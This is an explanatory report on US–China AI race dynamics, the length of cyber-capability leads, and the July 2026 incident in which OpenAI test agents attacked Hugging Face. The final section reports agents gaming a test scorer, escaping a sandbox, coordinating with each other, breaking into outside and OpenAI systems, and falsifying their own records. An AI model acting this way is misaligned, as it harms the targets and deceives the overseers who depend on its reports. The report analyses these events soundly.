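The last danger Katzke and Futerman describe is that the winner could lose its own democracy. Whoever controlled an AI able to overpower China could also use it against Americans, and a hurried, secret project would leave little room for oversight. Truman could not have governed the United States with atomic bombs, because a ruler who seizes power normally needs soldiers and officials to obey. An AI that did their work would remove that limit, so a weapon that defeats foreign rivals is more likely to threaten democracy at home if it is superintelligence than if it is the bomb. This does not show that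 Americans would be worse off winning than losing to an authoritarian rival, who could concentrate power in the same way.

The paper argues that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, because the three dangers make winning less attractive. In its illustrative figures, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice if the chance that the rival will also hold back is more than one in nine. But this threshold depends on the paper's low estimate of what a lone victory is worth. If it were worth 9, the rival would have to be at least 50 per cent likely to hold back. If it were worth more than 10, each country would do better to race whatever its rival did, and the race would be a prisoner's dilemma.

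In another of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. If imperfect inspections cut the 20 per cent to 5, holding back would be safer. Katzke and Futerman think such inspections are feasible because superintelligence would need enormous data centres. If developers learned to train it across many small sites, both cheating and targets for sabotage would be harder to detect.

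### How likely is a preventive attack?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash ask what would make a government go to war over AGI. Their main finding, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, is that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and think the first country to adopt AGI will stay ahead. Almost the same beliefs make people want to race.

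Import AI warns that advisers who explain to governments how powerful AI could become may help leaders prepare, but may also persuade them that they have to attack. A RAND exercise described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) gives this worry some support. In an imagined AGI crisis, participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

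Some American analysts already want to plan for intervention. In an August 2026 report for CNAS, Jacob Stokes recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI. He also wants the government to prepare to steal or copy China's AGI if China develops it first, and to study options that include military strikes on Chinese data centres. Yet he also says that AGI would not automatically make its owner dominant, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and power. Leaders who give this point more weight would have less reason to attack.

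Governments have more often been willing to disrupt the weapons programmes of countries without nuclear weapons, such as Iran. The United States declined to attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s and China in the 1960s. An open strike on an American or Chinese data centre therefore seems unlikely in 2026. Spying is close to certain and covert sabotage is quite plausible, because both are deniable and each country's hackers already prepare for both. An open attack would become much more likely if a government was convinced that it had only months left to act and that an attack would work.

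### Launching first or riding it out

A 2026 article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that deterrence fails when the prize is as large as AGI. It places Washington and Beijing in Tan's suicide region, where each rushes to launch an unsafe AGI before the other does. The article calls for changing the rules of the game, because more chips and bigger models would only bring disaster sooner.

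One assumption of the Lowy argument is that neither side can stop the other from launching. In the earlier suicide-region example, launching first was worth −130 and letting the rival launch was worth −200. If sabotaging the rival lowered a player's payoff by 50, success would leave the player with −50, since nobody would launch, and failure would leave it with −250. Sabotage would then be better than launching if it worked more than 60 per cent of the time. So the Lowy argument fails if sabotage is reliable, but holds if sabotage usually fails or only postpones the launch.

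*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which RAND published in April, proposes instead that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's AGI. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. The plan doesn't depend on winning the race or slowing it down. It draws on the Cold War, when the superpowers became less afraid of a surprise attack as their nuclear forces became harder to destroy.

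A country that expects to survive its rival's AGI has much less reason to attack, and it can start preparing without the rival's consent. Better-protected submarines and power grids help a country survive without stopping its rival from doing the same, but heavily protected AI projects are harder to sabotage, which could alarm a rival that relies on sabotage for its own safety. The plan also works only if a country can withstand a rival's AGI. People who think superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power will doubt that it can, and resilience against a foreign army may not help against an AI that nobody controls.

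### A crisis with three months' warning

Chinese intelligence might report that an American laboratory is three months from an intelligence explosion. The evidence might be that the laboratory has connected a huge new data centre, its researchers have stopped publishing, and a source says AI now runs most of its experiments. All this could also happen before the release of an ordinary new model.

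China asks to inspect the site. The Americans refuse, because inspectors could steal designs or learn which buildings to bomb. Chinese hackers then corrupt a training run. The laboratory restores an earlier copy, loses three weeks and moves its work to several guarded sites. Officials in Beijing see the extra secrecy as confirmation of the report.

Two advisers now disagree about how likely the report is to be right. The doubtful one puts the chance at 40 per cent. If it is right, she sees a 50 per cent chance of disaster for China, through American domination or a runaway AI, so she puts the risk of waiting at 20 per cent. The convinced adviser puts those probabilities at 80 and 90 per cent, which makes the risk 72 per cent by his estimate.

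Both consider nuclear war as bad as the disaster they want to prevent, and they agree about what each option would do. More covert sabotage would cut the danger by a fifth but carry a 3 per cent chance of nuclear war. Air strikes would halve it but carry a 15 per cent chance. Protecting China's nuclear forces and networks would also halve it, without risking war. The table shows the total chance of disaster or nuclear war.

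| China's choice | Doubtful adviser | Convinced adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 20% | 72% |
| More covert sabotage | 19% | 59% |
| Air strikes | 24% | 46% |
| Protect nuclear forces and networks | 10% | 36% |
| Protect them and also strike | 19% | 30% |

The doubtful adviser would protect China's forces but not strike the data centres. The convinced adviser would do both, because he thinks a strike would lower the danger from 36 to 30 per cent even after the protective measures. If the doubtful adviser's estimates are right, the strike would instead raise the danger from 10 to 19 per cent.

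If the Americans learn that China is considering a strike, they have a reason to finish sooner, since a superintelligence might be able to protect them. The three months could become two, which would leave China's advisers even less time to check the report.

The Americans could instead suspend the automated research for a few weeks and let inspectors confirm that it had stopped. They would lose part of their lead, but both advisers would have a reason to lower their estimates. The two governments would have to agree on the inspection methods before the crisis, because designing them and testing whether they reveal secrets could easily take longer than three months.

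## How long AI leads lasted in 2026

For a few weeks in the spring of 2026, Anthropic had a model that was better at breaking into computer networks than any other model outsiders had tested. Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April and gave it only to selected organisations. The case shows how long one developer had a dangerous ability to itself and what it could have done in that time, although Mythos Preview was not AGI and Anthropic did not try to stop anyone from building something similar.

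### Who got Mythos Preview

Anthropic said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human security researchers, Quartz (2026) reported. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. An attacker who already has access to part of the network needs 32 steps to take over the rest, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 on average.

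The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access.

Anthropic wanted defenders to have a head start. Its *Project Glasswing* names 11 partners that got the model at launch, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got it, according to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic’s Claude Mythos And ‘Project Glasswing’*. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

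By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026), the slow part of the work was now checking, reporting and repairing them. In June the company offered about 150 more organisations access, as its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains.

This plan makes sense only if the lead is short. A company that expected to keep its monopoly would have had no reason to hurry the repairs, and would probably not have given the model to Google, one of its main competitors.

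### How quickly others matched it

OpenAI took less than a month to match Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. Its GPT-5.5 model, which also appeared in April, finished as often as Mythos Preview had, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* By then Anthropic had a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished twice as often and also took over a second network that the first version had failed to take over.

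Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, was the first Chinese model to finish. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it in July. TechInformed reported that Moonshot later released the model's weights, or trained parameters, so that anyone could download and run it.

| Model | Developer | Results published, 2026 | Attempts that finished The Last Ones |
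|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | May | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Anthropic | May | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July | 1 of 10 |

One success in ten is a weak match. In another test, of whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and the leading American models averaged 76 per cent. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder.

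Moonshot's next model came much closer. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tests both models on three new networks with stronger security and finds them about equal. Mythos 5 dates from June. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and released its weights in November, so it was four or five months behind. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, then anyone could download a model that matched Mythos Preview about seven months after Anthropic announced it. Anthropic's lead therefore lasted a few weeks over its closest American rival and three to seven months over Chinese and open-weight developers, depending on what counts as a match.

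These figures fit AISI's July estimate, which covers hacking ability in general but no other abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from short exercises, and the seven-month figure comes from long attacks on simulated networks, for which AISI has fewer tests.

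A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap in ability. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long the tasks take humans. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. At the slower pace, a developer whose models can handle tasks only half as long as the leader's is eight months behind. At the faster pace, the same gap in ability is a lag of 4.7 months.

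The leaders also kept improving their models. In December AISI published tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that security specialists had reviewed, with no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences immediately, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 attempts before an unrelated fault stopped the last one, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

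No company kept a particular ability to itself for long, but the same few companies stayed ahead. By the time anyone could download a model as good as Mythos Preview, the leaders had much better ones. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the testers had switched off the safeguards that public users face. Nobody was defending Zero Energy either, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, in eight months the leading models went from three successes in ten attempts against a weak network to twelve in twelve against a hardened one.

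### Could Anthropic have stopped anyone?

To stop its rivals, Anthropic would have had to break into OpenAI, Google and several Chinese laboratories within weeks and do damage they could not repair. The break-ins might have worked. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which AI companies reach only the second or third level, while the fifth can withstand the best government hackers. Lasting damage is much harder to imagine, because engineers keep copies of their models, and their knowledge of how to build new ones would survive any attack on their computers. GPT-5.5 came out so soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview that OpenAI must have nearly finished it by then.

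Anthropic had a powerful tool for breaking into networks, but using it to attack competitors would also have been a serious crime, and a private company could not have resisted the police and courts.

A government could have done more with the same lead. Anthropic's partners found more than 200 serious flaws a day between the launch and late May. An intelligence agency with the only copy of the model could have kept such flaws secret and used some of them to hide software inside foreign laboratories. That access could have lasted long after other countries had equally good models, so even a lead of a few weeks might have been useful for spying and sabotage for much longer. But the agency would have had to turn flaws in general software into attacks on particular, closely watched laboratories.

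The newer models make this possibility more serious. OpenAI says it could not rule out that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached "Critical", the level of cyber ability at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real systems without human help. AISI's blog post on the Zero Energy tests says the tests support that rating and gives Astra's median cost as $168. A holder of such a model could attack far more targets than it could pay human experts to attack. But the targets could first use models only a few months older to find and fix their own weak points.

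### What shortens a lead

Competitors can learn from published research, as OpenAI did when it built its language models on a design from Google. They can also hire people who know how a rival's systems work. A group of former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. Even if a developer publishes only a successful test result, other laboratories learn that the goal is within reach.

Catching up may also be cheaper than leading. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument by Miles Brundage and a co-author that extra computing power and data bring smaller and smaller improvements. If so, the leader pays more for each improvement than a follower pays to reach the same level later.

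**Theft** could erase a lead overnight, because a spy who copies a model's weights gets the trained model without paying to train it. Companies need more than a few months to reach the top security levels, so a government that badly wants a model can probably steal it. The thief still needs computers to run the model and people who can improve it.

**Distillation** means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which a company can get through ordinary paid access. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The practice is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

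Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason for China's progress. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did badly at exploiting flaws. The public versions of American models have safeguards against helping hackers, so a company that copies their answers would get few good examples of an attack. But Kimi K3.1 Pro did much better within months, so if Moonshot had relied on copied answers, it soon found a way around this limit. Distillation also works only on a model that the follower can use, so it can't explain how OpenAI matched Mythos Preview in a few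 weeks and gives followers little help with the stronger models that leading companies keep for themselves.

**Open-weight releases** spread an ability to everyone immediately and permanently. A company can monitor the users of a closed model, ban some of them or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this once people have their own copies. Users can also train the safeguards out. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, and testers at AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

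These models can be very cheap to run. AISI put the price of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. So even if an American company stopped every Chinese company from copying its newest model, it could still face millions of people using an older equivalent.

### Computing power and chip controls

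China's main handicap is a shortage of good chips. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI compared one of the country's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* estimates that Horinger has about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. A training run that used all of Colossus 2 for one month would take about fourteen months at Horinger. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

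Chinese companies got around part of this shortage by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot would expect the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely.

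Such a delay would matter more than the lag on release day suggests. Suppose a new Chinese model is as good as the best American model of four months earlier. Just before its next release, its developer would be ten months behind if it releases a model every six months, and sixteen months behind if it releases one every year.

Chip controls can also push China to make its own chips sooner. In December DeepSeek said that Huawei's newest chips already handled a substantial share of the traffic for one of its models, TechNode reported. China could therefore keep using its existing AI, at least for some purposes, if the United States cut off every foreign chip. This does not show that Huawei can replace Nvidia, because running a finished model is easier than training a new one.

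### AI that speeds up AI research

Chip controls only slow the follower down. The idea that AI could make a lead grow by itself depends on AI doing the research, and in late 2026 there was good evidence that AI had begun to do it.

The independent evaluation group METR, which Anthropic gave access to internal data, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* the following month. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the extra speed probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers speed up too. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its own safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated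 progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what current ones had done.

OpenAI's figures are more dramatic but harder to interpret. In November it published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of how badly its models predict text they have not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR used this record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that the error had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Normally the decline would have slowed. However, a model that predicts code seven times better would not be seven times more useful, and the record covers only one company.

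OpenAI and Anthropic both seem to have sped up in the same year, so neither has left the other behind. The acceleration is a greater threat to developers that lack the computing power to run large numbers of AI researchers, including most Chinese developers. But AISI found in December that their lag in hacking ability had stayed about the same since July.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose a developer's AI becomes twice as capable every six months, and a rival follows the same path six months behind. The leader always has twice the rival's capability. Now suppose instead that the speed of progress doubles every six months, with the rival still six months behind. The leader gets one doubling in the first half-year, two in the second, four in the third and eight in the fourth.

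| Months from the start | Leader's advantage, steady progress | Leader's advantage, speed doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 12 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 18 | 2 times | 16 times |
| 24 | 2 times | 256 times |

METR estimates one doubling of speed for Anthropic, which corresponds to the second row. Nobody has shown that the later rows will follow. A shortage of computing power for experiments could limit research, or the easy improvements could run out.

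Copying also becomes more valuable as progress speeds up. If distillation cut the rival's lag from six months to three, the leader's advantage after two years would be 16 times instead of 256 times. If the rival stole the leader's current model, the advantage would disappear until the leader trained a better one.

Readers can't tell from a number like 16 who would win a conflict. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AI could dominate a rival only one step behind, partly for physical reasons. A slightly better AI might design slightly better drones, but a war would still depend on who had more of them. Robots cannot yet build weapons fast enough to turn a short lead in software into a large military one.

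The Zero Energy results support the opposite view. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the network, while GPT-6 Astra did so in every attempt it completed, so one step between models can make the difference between consistent failure and consistent success. But the network had no active defence. A real opponent one step behind would use its own AI to look for flaws, watch for intruders and cut off infected machines. AISI's tests do not show how often the better model would beat such a defence, which a country that wanted to disarm or shut down its rival would need to know.

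### RAND's model of economic dominance

A leader might not need a sudden jump in capability if its early advantage made it richer and it could spend the extra money on widening its lead. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), models this possibility. A decisive economic advantage is a self-reinforcing lead that grows until the follower can't afford any action that would restore the balance. It gives the leader the resources to dominate others, but it doesn't mean the leader wants to, and it doesn't by itself force anyone to obey.

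The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and AI can do any job a person can. It follows three gaps between them:

| Gap | What widens it | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of AI | AI that improves AI, and lessons learned from using it widely | Ideas spreading to the follower |
| Deployment, or how much work AI does in the economy | Better AI | Imitation, limits to demand and shortages of hardware |
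| Hardware | Investment paid for by higher income | The follower's own building |

Better AI spreads further through the economy. Wider use teaches developers how to improve it and brings in extra income to pay for more chips and data centres, which allow still wider use. The lead lasts only if this loop is stronger than the forces that close the gaps.

In the simplest case, where hardware is plentiful and investment adjusts quickly, the leader pulls away if β × ρ is greater than a × b. Here β is how strongly use improves AI, ρ is how strongly better AI increases use, and a and b are the rates at which the quality gap and the deployment gap would close on their own.

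Suppose both gaps would close at a rate of 0.2 a year. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, below 0.04, so the follower catches up. With the easiest assumptions about capital, a leader whose income is 50 per cent higher would be only about 22 per cent ahead after seven years. If β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, and the same lead grows to about 125 per cent over the same period. Neither case involves an intelligence explosion. If AI improves itself strongly enough for the quality gap to widen on its own, the lead grows even without the rest of the loop.

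A shortage of hardware slows the leader but can also protect its lead. If the leader spends enough of its extra income on chips and data centres, the follower stays short of them and falls further behind. In the simplest case, slow investment delays the leader's dominance but does not prevent it.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of a 20-year period with randomly chosen values. The leader began with a temporary head start of between three months and two years. The follower eventually caught up in about one run in five, almost regardless of the length of the head start, but a longer head start made the leader's victory more extreme. The table shows how often the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years.

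| Length of head start | Investment adjusts quickly | Investment adjusts slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

If a leader had 100 times its follower's income and spent 10 per cent of it on AI hardware, its annual hardware budget would be ten times the follower's entire income.

These percentages depend on the range of values chosen for self-improvement, so they are not the odds that a real leader will dominate. The values were drawn at random from −0.3, where the quality gap closes quickly, to 0.5, where the gap speeds its own growth, so about five runs in eight began with an intelligence explosion built in. Those runs made up all but 82 of the 2,024 that reached the hundredfold gap. The figure of 0.5 assumes that AI makes software progress four times as fast and that a quarter of the leader's extra progress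 never reaches the follower. If theft, distillation and published research passed on all of it, the figure would be zero. The model therefore shows what follows if a lead in AI speeds its own growth, but other evidence is needed to show that it will.

In the model, the hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to develop with an intelligence explosion, and longer without one. During that time, a rival can steal AI systems, build data centres or threaten war. The model does not include war, alliances or loss of control over AI.

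Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest measure was to both restrict the leader's hardware and slow its research. Its most forceful version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 per cent of cases with one. Acting earlier raised the 12 per cent to about 25 per cent. Limiting the leader's sales to other countries worked much less well. A follower that fears an intelligence explosion therefore has the most reason to act while the gap is small, but that is also when it is hardest to tell whether the lead would fade by itself.

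## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and why AI capabilities are hard to see

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Nobody had told the agents to do this. An agent is an AI system that works through a task by itself, for example by writing and running code. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, but it injured nobody, and American opinion polls changed little afterward.

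### What the agents did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never planned to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

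The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks were impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July one of them left a request for help in a system that supplied the agents with software, and others found it and replied. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later examined the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used this improvised message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

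The agents divided up the work. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited agents with nearly exhausted budgets to run experiments that would probably make those agents fail their own tasks. Together they did things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done.

Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But some had read the public paper describing the test, and they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got each answer. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions to copy. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass the test. The attack was futile because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they had got their answers.

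Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, but carried on because it might lead to a solution. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in.

OpenAI's technical report supplies most of the dates in this table.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
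|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff decide that the test need not stop |
| 4 to 7 July | The agents' activity crashes the software service; OpenAI repairs it and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet |
| 10 to 13 July | Agents find exposed passwords and break into Hugging Face |
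| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI system has attacked it |
| 19 and 20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity in its own network and connects it to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

OpenAI therefore had several chances to notice earlier. One of its teams had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the people who handled the July crash did not understand how important this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the June alert. OpenAI says the monitoring it uses for its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, but it had not applied that monitoring to these tests.

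The outside researchers worked at OpenAI for six days without payment and received more than a thousand complete transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. The evidence about the agents' behaviour is therefore good. However, the researchers did not investigate how OpenAI responded to the warnings, so the account of what its staff knew comes mainly from OpenAI.

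### The damage

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported finding no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets.

The agents also attacked OpenAI, and by 19 July they had full control of a group of its research computers. OpenAI says its customers' data and products were unaffected. The company locked away the research model's weights, delayed some training and tightened its security.

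The damage was modest for an attack by 700 agents, partly because they were looking for information about a test. Agents with the same access and a different aim could have deleted data or altered models that other companies download. The incident is good evidence that AI agents can work around a company's controls without being told to, but weaker evidence about how much harm they could do, because nobody knows how far they would have got against a better-prepared target.

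### The reaction

Journalists found the story hard to believe and hard to report. A reporter for Fortune (2026) printed out a 23-page account of the attack to read on the underground, and called it a "strange, stapled Sci-Fi novel". In August, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) covered two more reports, of 37 and 91 pages, which few people probably read unless their job required it.

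Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI admitted any part in it, which counts against dismissing the incident as publicity for OpenAI's models, as some people did. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that OpenAI lost control of its models, failed to notice for several days and had to deal with law enforcement, which would be a damaging way to advertise. A company can still benefit from describing a failure as proof that its product is powerful, which is a reason to be careful with the description but not to doubt that the attack happened.

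*OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports a better objection from security researchers, who thought the attack was noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. The August reports partly contradict this, because they describe several previously unknown flaws that the agents found. But the agents also used passwords that people had carelessly left on the internet, and OpenAI missed or misjudged clear warnings, so ordinary precautions might have prevented much of the attack.

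Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, argued that the incident was a real test of the hope that friendly AI will protect people from rogue AI, and that the hope "came up short". Hugging Face's AI did not keep the agents out, but the company says it detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI, days before OpenAI noticed anything.

### What the polls show

Americans were worried about AI before the attack. In February 2026, 63 per cent said it was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In May, YouGov (2026) put the share at 71 per cent. In late September, two months after the incident, 64 per cent of 2,140 adults said AI was developing too fast, according to Ortutay and Sanders's Associated Press report, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*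 (2026). The three polls gave respondents different answer choices, so small differences between the results mean little.

Quinnipiac University asked the same question in two polls, which provide the best comparison. In March, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 55 per cent of 1,397 adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. A September poll of the same name found 53 per cent.

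| Question | Before the incident | After the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI moving too fast? | 63% (Pew, February); 71% (YouGov, May) | 64% (Associated Press, September) |
| Will AI do more harm than good in your daily life? | 44% (Quinnipiac, April 2025); 55% (Quinnipiac, March 2026) | 53% (Quinnipiac, September 2026) |

Opinion on the second question moved by 11 points in the year before March 2026, when there was no comparable incident, and by only 2 points in the six months that included the attack. The 2-point change is within the polls' margin of error.

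Negative views of AI did rise in another series of polls. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) describes a September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 39 per cent said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August and the highest figure since pollsters first asked the question in March. But the incident may not be the cause, because the August and September polls both came after it, and by September the heads of some AI companies were also calling for a slowdown.

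No major pollster seems to have asked Americans what they knew about the incident, so the polls can't distinguish people who heard about it and were not alarmed from people who never heard about it.

### Why a nuclear test tells people more

The Castle Bravo test dug a crater more than a mile wide and made the crew of a fishing boat ill. In the attack on Hugging Face, "no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal", according to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argues that people should still take it seriously. Parents in the 1950s could also worry about fallout in their milk, while people outside the two companies in July 2026 had no reason to connect the attack with their own lives. *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* (Edelman) reports that polls in June and September found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced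 a cyber incident.

Explosions are also easy to compare. A reader who knows nothing about physics can understand that one bomb is a thousand times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. AI ability mostly shows up in specialist tests, and a reader has to know what a test requires to understand the score. A model that solves 60 per cent of the tasks in ExploitGym might be a modest tool or a serious danger, depending on how hard those tasks are and what the other 40 per cent involve.

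Specialists can be misled too. Many of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were failing their assigned tasks, so their scores would not have revealed what they could do. Testers often measure how well one agent works alone, but these agents achieved more by pooling their discoveries. The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they checked contained falsified passages, all on a small scale. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in such tampering.

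**Unreleased models** are even harder for outsiders to judge. The public had never used the model that did most of the damage, and OpenAI did not intend to sell it. Three months earlier, Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. When a company does not release its strongest model, the public depends on that company, or on the few testers it admits, to find out what the model can do.

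People who use a model's public version often see less of its ability than its developer does. OpenAI's public products have safeguards against hacking that the company left out of the July tests. Someone who asks a chatbot to break into a company and gets a refusal can't tell whether it could have done so. Many people also use free or older versions, or vividly remember one that made silly mistakes.

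The journalist Garrison Lovely described the problem early, in his 2025 essay "Why AI progress is increasingly invisible". He argued that the newest models were improving most at difficult work in science, mathematics and programming, and much less in the everyday conversations most people have with AI. Most people can tell whether a chatbot has written a decent birthday poem, but very few can tell whether it has found an unknown flaw in a server, and those few may need days to check.

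Public ratings of AI fit this argument. Gallup (2026) asks Americans whether AI does certain tasks better than people, about as well or worse. In 2026, opinion on several tasks had shifted from "better" to "about as well". The share of people rating AI above humans rose only for homework help, from 26 to 29 per cent. AI improved quickly over the same period, so these people either didn't see the improvement or didn't find it in the tasks they were asked about. Some may also have used AI more and become better at noticing its errors, which would have made their ratings more accurate for the systems they knew.

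In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 41.5 per cent of Americans at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". This is true in the sense that people build the systems and start them, but no human told the agents to attack Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI's staff did not know the attack was happening.

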